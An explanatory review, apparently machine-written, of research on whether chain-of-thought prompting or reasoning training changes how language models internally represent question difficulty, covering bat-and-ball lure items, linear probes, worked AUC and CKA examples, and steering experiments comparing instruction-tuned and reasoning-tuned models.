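# Does chain-of-thought reasoning change how a language model represents question difficulty, or only its answers?

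## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

The bat-and-ball problem is a short arithmetic puzzle that psychologists use to study how people resist a first impression. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. What does the ball cost? The answer that first comes to mind is 10 cents, which is wrong because a one-dollar bat would cost only 90 cents more than a 10-cent ball. If the ball costs x cents, the bat costs x + 100, so 2x + 100 = 110 and the ball costs 5 cents. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, made the problem the first item of the three-item Cognitive Reflection Test. He noticed that 10 cents was by far the most common wrong answer, and that people who answered 5 cents had often written 10 first and crossed it out, but never the reverse.

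Large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, can make the same mistake. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) tested OpenAI's models on 150 new problems of Frederick's three types. An early model, GPT-3-davinci-003, gave the tempting answer to 80% of them and the correct answer to 5%. When the researchers added the sentence "Let's use algebra to solve this problem", the model wrote out steps every time and gave the tempting answer to 29% of the problems.

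If a model answers 10 cents directly but 5 cents after writing out its steps, its output has changed, but its representation of the problem's difficulty may not have. Its internal state after processing the question may already have differed from its state after a question with no trap, without that difference affecting the direct answer. Or the difference may appear, or grow, only with reasoning or with training to reason. Researchers can't distinguish between these possibilities from outputs alone, so they examine the model's internal states.

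In people, too, whether someone seems to have registered a question's difficulty depends on what the experimenter measures. Brisson, Schaeken and colleagues (2018), in *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity*, summarise experiments in which people who give the tempting answer to a trap question take longer and feel less confident than they do on a version with no trap. In *Biased but in Doubt*, participants solved only 20% of problems that set an intuitive belief against a statistic, compared with 95% of control problems, and their confidence was about 10% lower on the conflicting problems. But when Frederick asked people what share of others would solve the bat-and-ball problem, those who gave the tempting wrong answer, 10 cents, guessed 92%, while those who gave the correct answer, 5 cents, guessed 62%. By that measure, the people who got the problem wrong thought it was easier.

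### Prompts, switches and training

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. Experimenters produce one in three ways, and papers often use the same term for all three.

The simplest way to get a model to use chain-of-thought reasoning is to ask for steps in the prompt. Kojima (2022) found in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer raised scores on arithmetic, symbolic and logical benchmarks. Adding this sentence doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training.

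Some newer models have a thinking mode, a switch that turns long reasoning on or off without changing the model's weights. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes this switch in Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose internals anyone can inspect. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains how it works. With thinking on, the model writes its reasoning inside a marked block. With thinking off, the software places an empty block at the start of the model's turn, and the model has learned to answer directly after it. The two conditions therefore differ in a few input tokens as well as in the reasoning.

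Turning thinking mode off does not guarantee a direct answer. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) found explicit inference in 99.9% of the answers that DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave to open-ended questions with thinking disabled. A strict instruction to give only the answer produced bare answers about 40% of the time across five models, and it lowered their accuracy on these questions by about 15 percentage points. Some models have no working off setting. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) requested a thinking budget of zero from DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 thinking variant, and both still generated more than 1,000 reasoning tokens per call on average. Researchers who report a "no reasoning" condition therefore have to check what the model wrote.

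Training is the route that alters the weights. An instruction-tuned model has learned to follow requests but has had no special training to write long reasoning. A reasoning-tuned model has learned to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers make reasoning-tuned models by imitation or by reinforcement learning, and many models go through both. In imitation, the model learns to reproduce existing reasoning traces. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems, a checker grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The Qwen team first trained its flagship models on filtered traces from an earlier reasoning model, QwQ-32B, and then applied reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with automatic checks. DeepSeek-R1 also combines reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on examples, as *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering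 Vectors* (2025) recounts. The DeepSeek team then used imitation to distill R1's reasoning into Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

A matched pair is an instruction-tuned model and a reasoning-tuned model of the same architecture and size, usually with a common base model. For example, Liu and Sreedhar compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Llama-8B in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*. Because their weights differ, the two models can differ internally on the same prompt before either generates any text, whereas a prompt or a switch affects a model only through the text it takes in.

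Reasoning does not always improve answers. Kraishan gave 30 decision vignettes covering six biases to models from four families, turning thinking on and off in Claude and GPT-5.1 and comparing sibling models for DeepSeek and Qwen. The reasoning versions were no less biased, scoring 0.031 higher on average on a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias (95% interval −0.010 to 0.074). *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) reports the reverse of the usual pattern on Frederick-style questions: when Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro played people from 150 profiles, turning thinking off eliminated most of their tempting answers. Role-play is a special case, since a convincing imitation of a person will sometimes miss the trap, but the result is still a reason not to assume that more reasoning means fewer tempting answers.

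### Lure items, human difficulty and model difficulty

The word "difficulty" covers three properties in this literature, and a result about one of them need not hold for the others.

A lure item is a question with a tempting wrong answer, and its control item is a matched question without that temptation. Brisson and colleagues give the usual control for the bat-and-ball problem, in which the total stays the same but the bat costs a dollar, so 10 cents is the correct answer. *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* uses a looser match. Its lure item is about a postcard and a pen, while its control is about a magazine and a banana that cost 290 cents together, with the magazine costing 200. Whether a question has a lure has little to do with how much work it takes. Frederick's respondents missed the bat-and-ball problem far more often than a problem about a banana and a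 bagel that cost 37 cents together and differ by 13 cents, which calls for more computation but has no obvious wrong answer to tempt them.

Control items also show whether a model has only learned to avoid the obvious answer. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 solved 98.8% of familiar riddles but only 30.1% of altered versions that contained no trick, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 91.1% of the altered versions. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) ran a similar check on a system called Jev, using questions with four answer options. Jev chose correctly on 99% of lure questions and on 96% of controls where the intuitive answer was right, so a general tendency to avoid intuitive answers cannot explain its score.

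The lure rate is the share of lure items on which a model gives the tempting answer. It can fall by more than accuracy rises, because a model can also make other errors. In the experiment by Hagendorff and colleagues, chain-of-thought reasoning reduced GPT-3's lure rate from 80% to 29%, but correct answers rose only from 5% to 28% because other errors, often miscalculations, grew from 15% to 43%.

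Human difficulty is how hard people find a question, and it comes in degrees. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) measure it from people's results on mathematics competition problems, using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and the problems' difficulty together. A competition problem can be hard without containing a lure.

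Model difficulty is how often a given model fails a question, so it depends on the question, the model and the test conditions. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) built 200 variants of the bat-and-ball problem with an instruction to answer with just the number, and tested two OLMo3 models, of 7 and 32 billion parameters, throughout their initial training. The smaller model mostly kept giving the tempting wrong answer. Late in training, the larger one switched back and forth between that answer and the correct one from one saved version to another, so the difficulty of the same questions changed repeatedly for that model. Some datasets instead use an average over other models. The second set of labels that Lugoloobi and Russell use, for grade-school word problems, is based on the success rates of many language models and may fit any single model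 poorly.

If reasoning improves a model's answers, model difficulty falls by definition, because it is the model's failure rate. The bat-and-ball problem remains a lure item, because the lure is in its wording, and people find it as hard as before. Hidden states that separate lure items from controls, or problems people find hard from those they find easy, may therefore stay the same while the answers improve. They may also change, and only measurement can settle which. A study that compares "difficulty" before and after reasoning has to specify its labels, because reasoning can change the model difficulty labels themselves.

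### Layers, hidden states and probes

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors go through a stack of layers, each of which revises the vector at every position using information from that position and the ones before it. The model then uses the last layer's vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Hagendorff and colleagues compare that growing text to a notepad. The model can't revisit a starting assumption within a single run, or pass, but the steps it has already written become input for later passes.

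A hidden state is the vector a model computes at one layer for one token position. A 32-layer model processing a 50-token question produces 1,600 hidden states, each typically thousands of numbers long. Much of the work on difficulty studies the prompt-end state, which is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, when the model has processed the whole question but has not started its answer.

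A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher fits to a model's hidden states without changing the model. For a hidden state h, the probe multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, giving a score s = w · h + b. Fitting means choosing w and b so that lure items score high and control items score low or, for graded labels, so that the score follows the grade. Researchers must test the probe on questions not used to fit it, since a probe with thousands of weights can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred questions. For example, Lugoloobi and Russell collected hidden states for 500 problems per dataset, at every layer and at several positions near the end of the prompt. For each layer and position, they fitted a separate probe on four fifths of the problems and checked its ranking on the remaining fifth, repeating this until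 every fifth had served as the test.

If a probe scores well on unseen questions, the label is linearly decodable from the hidden states. This does not show that the model uses the information, and the probe may be detecting something that only correlates with the label, such as the words "more than".

### An AUC worked by hand

Researchers often summarise a two-class probe's performance by its AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the probe scores a random item of one class above a random item of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. For example, if four lure items have probe scores of 2.1, 1.4, 0.9 and 0.2, and four control items have scores of 1.0, 0.1, −0.5 and −1.2, there are 16 pairs of one lure item and one control. The lure items at 2.1 and 1.4 each score higher than all four controls, and those at 0.9 and 0.2 each score higher than every control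 except the one at 1.0. The lure item therefore scores higher in 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 14 pairs, and the AUC is 14/16 = 0.875.

Suppose also that these scores come from the prompt-end state. Suppose the model gives the answers below, directly in one condition and after a chain of thought in the other.

| Probe score of lure item | Controls it outscores | Direct answer | Answer after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
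| 2.1 | 4 of 4 | tempting | correct |
| 1.4 | 4 of 4 | tempting | correct |
| 0.9 | 3 of 4 | tempting | correct |
| 0.2 | 3 of 4 | correct | correct |

Correct answers rise from one to four, and the lure rate falls from 75% to zero. The AUC stays at 0.875 because its calculation does not use the answers.

The same eight scores give a different result when the label is model difficulty. If the model solves all the controls, then when answering directly it fails three items and solves five, which makes 15 pairs of one failed and one solved item. The scores order 14 of these pairs correctly, so the AUC is 0.933. After reasoning, the model fails no items, so the AUC is undefined because there are no pairs to compare.

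The AUC can also change when the answers don't. If the control at 1.0 dropped to 0.15, the lure item would score higher than the control in all 16 pairs, and the AUC would reach 1.0 without any answer changing. An unchanged AUC does not imply unchanged hidden states, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every score, for example, would not change it. Researchers can also fit a separate probe to each model in a matched pair, and the two probes may reach the same AUC with quite different weights. Equal AUCs then show that lure items and controls are about equally separable in the two models. Finding out whether the models separate them along the same direction requires a further test, such as applying one model's probe to the other's hidden states.

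## Theory: which hidden states reasoning can change, and how far training changes them

A chain of thought can change hidden states only in its own text and the text after it. This is because language models use causal attention, where each layer computes the state at a position only from that position and earlier ones.

Let x₁, x₂, … be the tokens of a text and θ the model's weights. Before the first layer, the vector at position t depends only on the token x_t and its place in the text. The first layer computes a new vector at position t from the vectors at positions 1 to t, so the result depends only on tokens x₁ to x_t. The second layer does the same with the first layer's vectors, each of which depends only on tokens up to its own position, and the argument repeats up the stack. For every layer ℓ there is therefore a function G_ℓ such that

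h_ℓ(t) = G_ℓ(x₁, …, x_t; θ).

The formula does not include tokens after position t, so if a model reads the bat-and-ball problem and then writes 500 words of algebra, the hidden states on the question's words are the same, apart from rounding error, as if it had immediately answered "10 cents". Only earlier text or different weights can change them.

### What each way of eliciting reasoning can change

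Kojima's sentence "Let's think step by step" comes after the question, so it doesn't change any hidden state on the question's tokens. The prompt-end state can differ, because the prompt now ends on a different token and includes an extra instruction. A researcher who compares prompt-end states with and without the sentence is comparing different positions in different texts, so some of the difference will come from the words of the instruction.

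The same argument applies to Qwen3's thinking mode, because the empty block that turns thinking off comes after the question. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Qwen3-8B averaged 63.1% on three sets of competition mathematics problems with thinking on and 19.3% with thinking off. The hidden states on the question's tokens are identical in both modes, so the gap of nearly 44 points must come entirely from what the model computes after the question. A comparison of the two modes' hidden states on lure items can likewise find a difference only at positions after the question.

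An instruction that comes before the question, by contrast, can alter all of the question's hidden states. If the software writes a reasoning-effort setting, such as "high" or "low", into the system message at the top of the prompt, that setting is among the tokens x₁ to x_t for every position t in the question. A probe study that varies the setting can therefore find a change in the difficulty represented at the question's tokens. The formula doesn't guarantee such a change, since the model may process the question in much the same way whatever the setting.

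Training changes θ, which changes the function G_ℓ at every layer that depends on the altered weights. Training can therefore change any of these states.

| What the experimenter changes | States on the question's tokens | Prompt-end state |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes a chain instead of a short answer, after the same prompt | Identical | Identical |
| "Let's think step by step" after the question | Identical | Can differ |
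| An empty thinking block after the question | Identical | Can differ |
| A reasoning-effort setting before the question | Can differ | Can differ |
| The weights, through training | Can differ | Can differ |

Each token the model writes in its chain adds a new state at every layer, and these states can hold information that the question's states do not. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that as several models worked through planning puzzles with obscured action names, their states for those actions gradually approached a representation shared across naming schemes, levelling off after about 7,000 tokens. A model may also restate the question in its chain, and the states on that second copy depend on everything written before it. If a difficulty signal differs between the prompt and the chain, the model has computed a new state at a later position without changing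 the earlier one.

### Why difficulty should usually stay recoverable

After retraining changes the weights, the formula no longer guarantees that the hidden states stay the same, but there is still a reason to expect them to keep information about difficulty. For a fixed set of questions and human results, the presence of a lure and human difficulty are both functions of the question text and don't depend on the model's weights. Call either function d(x), where x is the text. If the hidden states keep enough information to reconstruct x, some classifier could compute d(x) from them. To lose information about difficulty completely, the model would have to discard the features of the text on which difficulty depends.

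Model difficulty needs more care because retraining changes its labels. The old model's failure rates are still a fixed function of the text, though, so a researcher could try to read them from the new model's hidden states.

This argument proves less than it may appear to. It applies best to all the states on the question taken together, since a single prompt-end vector may well have dropped some of the text. It also allows a classifier of any complexity, and linear probes are much weaker than that. Suppose each state is a single number, with two lure items at 2 and −2 and two controls at 0.5 and −0.5. Squaring the number separates the classes perfectly, giving 4 for the lure items and 0.25 for the controls. But a linear probe can only rank the four items by that number, in ascending or descending order, and its AUC is 0.5 either way.

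So information about difficulty persists by default, but three things can change: whether a linear probe can read it, which direction it lies along, and whether later layers use it. Training might also strengthen the signal, because a model that learns to write long chains for hard problems and short ones for easy problems could use an early estimate of difficulty. But the architecture doesn't require it to form one at the end of the prompt, since it can also find out how hard a problem is by trying to solve it.

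### A rotation that a retrained probe cannot detect

Difficulty can move to another direction without any information being lost. Suppose each hidden state has two coordinates. The first separates lure items from controls, and the second tracks something unrelated, such as the question's length relative to the average. Suppose training then rotates every state by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a).

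| Item | State before | State after | Old probe, before | Old probe, after | Retrained probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lure, long | (2, 3) | (−3, 2) | 2 | −3 | 2 |
| Lure, short | (2, −3) | (3, 2) | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Control, slightly long | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Control, slightly short | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | −2 | 1 | −2 |

The old probe scores items by the first coordinate. Before the rotation, both lure items score higher than both controls, so the AUC is 1. After the rotation, the first coordinate holds length with its sign reversed. The short lure item then scores higher than both controls and the long one scores higher than neither, so the lure item ranks higher in two of the four lure-control pairs and the AUC is 0.5. A probe fitted to the new states uses the second coordinate, which gives each item the same score it had before the rotation, so its AUC is 1.

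This holds for any rotation and any number of dimensions. If R is the rotation, w the old probe's weights and h the original hidden state, then a probe with weights Rw gives the rotated state Rh the score Rw · Rh = w · h, because rotating two vectors together leaves their dot product unchanged. A researcher who reused the old probe would therefore report that the signal had vanished, even though a new probe fitted to the rotated states would show no change.

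Researchers often summarise how much a whole set of states has changed with linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA. They run the same n inputs through both models and stack the states into two tables, X and Y, with one row per input and one column per coordinate. After subtracting each column's mean, they compute

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. In effect, CKA takes every pair of inputs and asks whether those that have similar states in one model also have similar states in the other. In the example, XᵀX has 16 and 20 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the sum of its squared entries is 256 + 400 = 656. The rotation leaves that sum unchanged in all three tables, and CKA is 656/656 = 1. By this measure nothing has happened to the states, although the old probe has stopped working.

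### The possible outcomes and what each predicts

Researchers can distinguish most of the ways training might affect a difficulty signal by using the two kinds of probe together with steering. In steering, they add a vector along the probe's direction to the hidden states while the model runs and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

| Outcome | Probe retrained on the new model | Probe transferred from the old model | Steering in the new model |
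|---|---|---|---|
| Same signal, used | Scores as before | Scores as before | The old direction changes behaviour |
| Same signal, unused | Scores as before | Scores as before | The old direction does no more than a random vector of the same size |
| Re-encoded | Scores about as before | Falls, to chance if the new direction is unrelated | The old direction loses its specific effect; the new one may have one |
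| Lost | Falls towards chance | Falls towards chance | No difficulty direction left to steer along |
| Strengthened | Scores higher | Scores higher if the direction is the same | An effect only if the model also uses the signal |

Training can change the signal itself or whether the model uses it. An instruction-tuned model might represent trap questions differently from ordinary ones at the end of the prompt but not use that difference when it answers. Training could then teach it to respond to the difference by writing out the steps. Both probes would score the same in the two models, but steering would have a specific effect only in the reasoning-tuned one. The answer to the title question would then be that reasoning training changed only how the model uses the representation.

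Each of these tests can mislead. If training shifts every state by the same amount, a transferred probe keeps its AUC but may put all the items on one side of its cutoff, which drops its accuracy to 50% on a balanced set. A steering experiment may fail because it used the wrong layer or too small a vector, or succeed because the direction also carries something other than difficulty. A linear probe alone also can't easily establish that information was lost, since the information may have moved into a form the probe can't read, as in the example with 2 and −2.

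### Reinforcement learning moves representations less than imitation does

The room for re-encoding or loss depends partly on how far training moves the hidden states overall. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) followed models through mid-training and then reinforcement learning. Mid-training used about 27 billion tokens, mixing general text with mathematics, code and science, including written-out reasoning. The researchers ran 200 inputs from each of three sources (Wikipedia, web pages and grade-school mathematics problems) through the saved versions of three models, each with about 8 billion parameters, and compared the states layer by layer.

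Mid-training changed the models' representations much more than reinforcement learning did. CKA between the mid-trained model and the one after reinforcement learning stayed above 0.998 at every layer, for every model and source. Between the base model and the mid-trained one, it was about 0.63 at the final layer on the mathematics problems for IBM's Granite-3.3, and it fell to about 0.41 at layer 48 for Nemotron-H, which combines attention with another type of layer. Mid-training also taught Granite to write long reasoning. Its median answer to a competition mathematics problem grew from 120 to 2,254 tokens during that stage, and reinforcement learning then shortened it to 1,700.

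Llama-3.1's accuracy on 200 held-out mathematics problems, however, rose at both stages, from 2.6% as a base model to 43.1% after mid-training and 64.6% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning added those last 21.5 points with a CKA of at least 0.9996 on mathematics inputs. It also changed only about 5% of the weights by at least 1%, while mid-training changed more than 90% of them by that much. When Runwal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to base models, the weights changed by about the same small amount, but most of the models improved far less, and their scores on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, stayed near zero.

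Runwal and colleagues averaged the hidden states over all tokens of each input before comparing them. In a 50-token question, the prompt-end state makes up one fiftieth of that average, so if the representation of difficulty changed only in that state, these figures could easily fail to show it.

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, kept the tokens separate. Their main comparison used three models of 1.5 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was trained from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by imitating R1's reasoning, and Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B was trained from the DeepSeek model by prolonged reinforcement learning. On the same chain-of-thought texts, CKA was high between the models before and after reinforcement learning, and lower between the models before and after imitation.

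They also compared each token's ten nearest neighbours, the other tokens with the most similar states, before and after training. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, the average overlap was 0.484 for reinforcement learning and 0.068 for imitation. That corresponds to between six and seven shared neighbours out of ten for reinforcement learning and little more than one for imitation. So even reinforcement learning rearranged the fine structure a good deal, although the overall layout held.

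Two of their other tests bear on the rotation example. One correlates each coordinate in the old model with the same coordinate in the new one. In the example, that correlation is zero for both coordinates even though CKA is 1, so this test detects a change that CKA does not. Chan and colleagues found much higher correlations after reinforcement learning than after imitation. Reinforcement learning clearly disrupted the coordinate-by-coordinate match only when it was prolonged. The other test took a linear probe that sorted news articles by topic in the old model and applied it to the new one. The probe transferred better across reinforcement learning than across imitation. Topic is a much easier property than difficulty, but this is the right kind of test, and it could be repeated with a difficulty probe.

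They found that better reasoning mostly did not give a model a better general-purpose representation of text. They gave base and reasoning models the same further training to turn them into embedding models, which convert a text into a single vector for search and comparison. In each of four pairs that differed by reinforcement learning, the two models scored within 0.19 points of each other on a large multilingual benchmark. In a pair that differed by supervised training, the reasoning model scored 12 points lower on that benchmark but slightly higher on two others.

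High similarity after reinforcement learning is weak evidence about the many matched pairs in difficulty research that include an R1-distilled model. Distilled models are trained by imitation, and Chan and colleagues found larger changes after imitation than after reinforcement learning. The other model in the pair is often an instruction-tuned model, which training has also changed from the shared base model, but differently.

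Reinforcement learning can also shift representations. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics. CKA with the original model stayed above 0.9 on mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers on requests that called for an external tool, such as a weather service. In a second run, they trained the model to use tools, and CKA dropped to roughly 0.86–0.88 in the first few layers on both tool requests and mathematics problems, so representations can shift even on the kind of task being trained. It is unclear why these values are so much lower than those of Runwal and colleagues, since the starting models, training data and test inputs all differ. The first run suggests that lure items and riddles may differ enough from a model's training problems for their representations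 to shift more than those of mathematics questions.

### What a high CKA leaves open

CKA gives most weight to the directions along which the states vary most, and a difficulty direction need not be one of them. Suppose states have two uncorrelated coordinates, the first with 16 times the variance of the second, and difficulty lies entirely in the second. If training sets the second coordinate to zero for every question, it removes difficulty completely, but CKA between the old and new states is still 16/√(16² + 1²) ≈ 0.998, about as high as the lower bound that Runwal and colleagues report. Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates, so a single direction can easily account for less of the variance than the 1/17 in this example.

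A low CKA is just as ambiguous. If difficulty and an unrelated property have equal variance, and training multiplies the unrelated coordinate by 10, CKA falls to 0.71, but the old difficulty probe gives every question the same score as before. A drop like the one on tool requests could therefore occur even if training left the difficulty direction unchanged. Chan and colleagues warn against treating CKA as a proxy for linear separability, citing work in which researchers changed CKA substantially with little effect on a network's behavior.

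A CKA value near 1 still makes a wholesale reorganisation of the hidden states unlikely. If coordinate-by-coordinate correlations are also high, a rotation of the main directions is unlikely too. But researchers have to probe for a single direction to learn about it.

### Large differences at the prompt end

None of the comparisons so far isolates the prompt-end state, which most difficulty probes read. Wang, Zhu and Li (2026) isolate it in an appendix to *CausalFlip*. They fine-tuned three versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on yes/no questions about cause and effect, each time training only a small set of added weights. The first version learned to give only the answer, and the second learned to write a short reasoning step before it. The third also started from written reasoning, but training gradually stopped rewarding the model for reproducing it, beginning with the earliest tokens. The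 aim was to move the reasoning into the weights.

| Question set | CKA, written reasoning vs answer only | CKA, written vs gradually masked reasoning | Accuracy, answer only | Accuracy, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | 0.49 | 0.99 | 52.4% | 89.2% |
| Chain | 0.38 | 0.90 | 63.9% | 69.0% |
| Collider | 0.39 | 0.94 | 65.5% | 85.6% |

The first column names the causal pattern that links the three events in a question. The answer-only version and the version that wrote out its reasoning had very different hidden states at the end of the prompt, with an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. If these figures were about difficulty, they would be strong evidence that training a model to reason changes how it represents difficulty.

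They probably reflect what each model is about to write. Wang and colleagues took the states from the final layer, which the model uses directly to choose its next token. The answer-only version is about to write "Yes" or "No", while the version with written reasoning is about to begin a sentence, so their final-layer states have to differ even if both models represent the question identically a few layers earlier. This may also explain the high similarity in the third column. Wang and colleagues interpret it as evidence that the third version had internalised the reasoning, but at test time that version also writes reasoning steps before its answer, so both models are about to produce similar text. Comparing states from the middle layers, or probing for a specific property, would help separate these explanations. The current comparison shows that a small amount of training can drastically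 change the prompt-end state, but not what has changed in it.

### Added features and constant shifts

Training can also add to a representation without removing what was there. In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) looked for such additions in Qwen models and their fine-tuned variants using a crosscoder, a separate network trained to describe the hidden states of two models with a single list of features. Each feature corresponds to a direction in each model's states. It is shared if its direction is strong in both models, and model-specific if it is strong in only one. They found features for self-reflection and for checking a computation, and some reasoning features were specific to the distilled models. Adding these features to the hidden states could make a model overthink or adopt a more incisive style.

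A new feature for "check this calculation" could raise accuracy on trap questions without changing an older difference between lure items and controls. Baek and Tegmark studied only one model family, in a workshop paper, and did not test for difficulty, so their results support this possibility but don't show that it happens.

An even smaller change can improve reasoning. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze all of a model's weights and used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer, which the model adds to its hidden states. On mathematical reasoning, this matched the accuracy of models whose weights were trained with reinforcement learning. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the vectors add roughly 130,000 more, or about 0.0016%.

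Such a vector v cannot change how questions differ from one another at the layer where the model adds it. A probe's score goes from w · h + b to w · h + b + w · v, so every question's score shifts by the same amount. The ranking of the questions, the AUC and the CKA are the same whether computed from the states just before or just after the addition. The later layers are nonlinear and can turn this uniform shift into different effects for different questions, which is presumably how the accuracy improves. A probe at those layers might therefore find a change in the difficulty signal. The experiment shows that a model can reach the accuracy of full reinforcement learning on mathematics when training cannot rewrite, question by question, what its layers compute from the text. It does not show that ordinary reinforcement learning works the same way, since two kinds of training can reach the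 same accuracy in different ways.

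## Instruction-tuned and reasoning-tuned models compared on bias problems

If reasoning training only teaches a model to use a difficulty signal it already had, steering along that signal should have a specific effect only after the training. Liu and Sreedhar compared instruction-tuned and reasoning-tuned models in an ICML 2026 workshop paper, and their steering experiments found the opposite pattern. Pushing an instruction-tuned Llama model's hidden states along the probe's direction changed how often it gave tempting wrong answers. The same procedure had almost no effect on a reasoning-tuned model of the same architecture, although a probe could still read the distinction from its states.

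### Lure rates in two model families

The benchmark has 470 contrastive items in 11 categories of bias, including base-rate neglect, the conjunction fallacy and framing. Base-rate neglect means letting a description outweigh a statistic. In a group of 995 accountants and 5 artists, a randomly chosen member who writes poetry and wears bright scarves is still probably an accountant. The conjunction fallacy means judging a combination more likely than one of its parts, such as thinking that a keen runner is more likely to be a teacher who enters marathons than to be a teacher. A framing effect occurs when rewording the same facts changes a choice, as when a 90% survival rate sounds better than a 10% death rate.

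| Model | Training | Lure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 33.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning-tuned | 25.5% |
| OLMo-3 7B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 14.9% |
| OLMo-3 32B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 19.6% |
| OLMo-3 32B Think | Reasoning-tuned | 0.4% |

The larger OLMo Think model gave the tempting "lure" answer on only one or two items in the whole benchmark, while R1-Distill still gave it about a quarter of the time and remained highly vulnerable on base-rate and conjunction items. Size alone can't explain the OLMo result, because the larger Instruct model had a higher lure rate than the smaller one.

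Its advantage over Llama is also uncertain. If all 470 items contain a lure and the two models' answers are independent, the 7.7-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. If half the items are controls, the margin is about 8 points, and the difference could be due to chance.

### Why avoiding the lure is not the same as being right

As the GPT-3 results showed, a model can avoid the lure and still be wrong. This matters more for arithmetic problems, where many other mistakes are possible. The accountant problem has only two sensible answers, so a model that avoids "artist" will usually be right. Liu and Sreedhar therefore analyse the lure rate together with accuracy and the rate of other responses, rather than treating a lower lure rate as a gain in correctness.

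The scoring rule can also change the result, especially for models that write a lot. A chain of thought often mentions the tempting answer in order to reject it: "This sounds like an artist, but 995 of the 1,000 are accountants." A program that searches the whole response for the lure would count that as a failure, while one that reads only the final answer would count it as correct. But if a model reaches its length limit while still reasoning, it gives no final answer, which lowers its lure rate under final-answer scoring without increasing the number of correct answers.

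Liu and Sreedhar report that their lure rates depended on the scorer and on how much of the benchmark they included. The figures of 33.2% and 25.5% come from rescoring saved responses by their final answers.

Kraishan measured bias without requiring a correct answer. Each scenario has a neutral version and one with the biasing detail, and the model answers both on a 7- or 11-point scale. The bias score is based on how far the answer shifts in the direction psychologists expect for people. This works well for anchoring, where a number in the question pulls estimates towards it, but the score can't show whether the model solved anything.

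### The steering experiment

In the steering test, Liu and Sreedhar used the direction of a linear probe fitted to hidden states from before the model began to write. They multiplied this vector by a fixed strength α between −5 and +5 and added it to the hidden states throughout generation. They tested the three bias categories in which the models were vulnerable.

Llama's lure rate fell steadily as α increased, from 69% at −5 to 31% at +5. Liu and Sreedhar report a difference of 37.5 points, which would fit unrounded rates of 68.75% and 31.25%. None of the steered outputs was incoherent, so the vector didn't change the answers just by breaking the model's language. The lure rate also moved in opposite directions for positive and negative α, which suggests a more specific effect than general disruption. However, Liu and Sreedhar's abstract doesn't mention a comparison with random vectors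 of the same size, which would show how much of the effect is specific to this direction.

They then tried the procedure on R1-Distill at four layers, including the one where its probe performed best. The lure rate varied slightly with no consistent trend, and at layer 31 it changed by 5.0 points over the range of α. If both models answered the same items, the smallest number of items that fits all these figures is 80. The difference between the highest and lowest lure rates would then be 30 answers for Llama and 4 for R1-Distill, and a difference of 4 could be noise.

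A linear probe could still decode the bias distinction in R1-Distill. The abstract gives no AUC for either model and no layer-by-layer probe scores, so it doesn't show whether the signal was stronger, weaker or unchanged after reasoning training.

### Why the push may have failed in R1-Distill

One explanation is that R1-Distill no longer uses the signal. Its state at the end of the prompt might still differ between lure items and controls, while its answer depends on the steps it writes afterwards. This would fit the idea that reasoning changes how a model reaches its answers without changing the earlier representation. But the same result would occur if the experiment didn't disturb the signal enough to have an effect.

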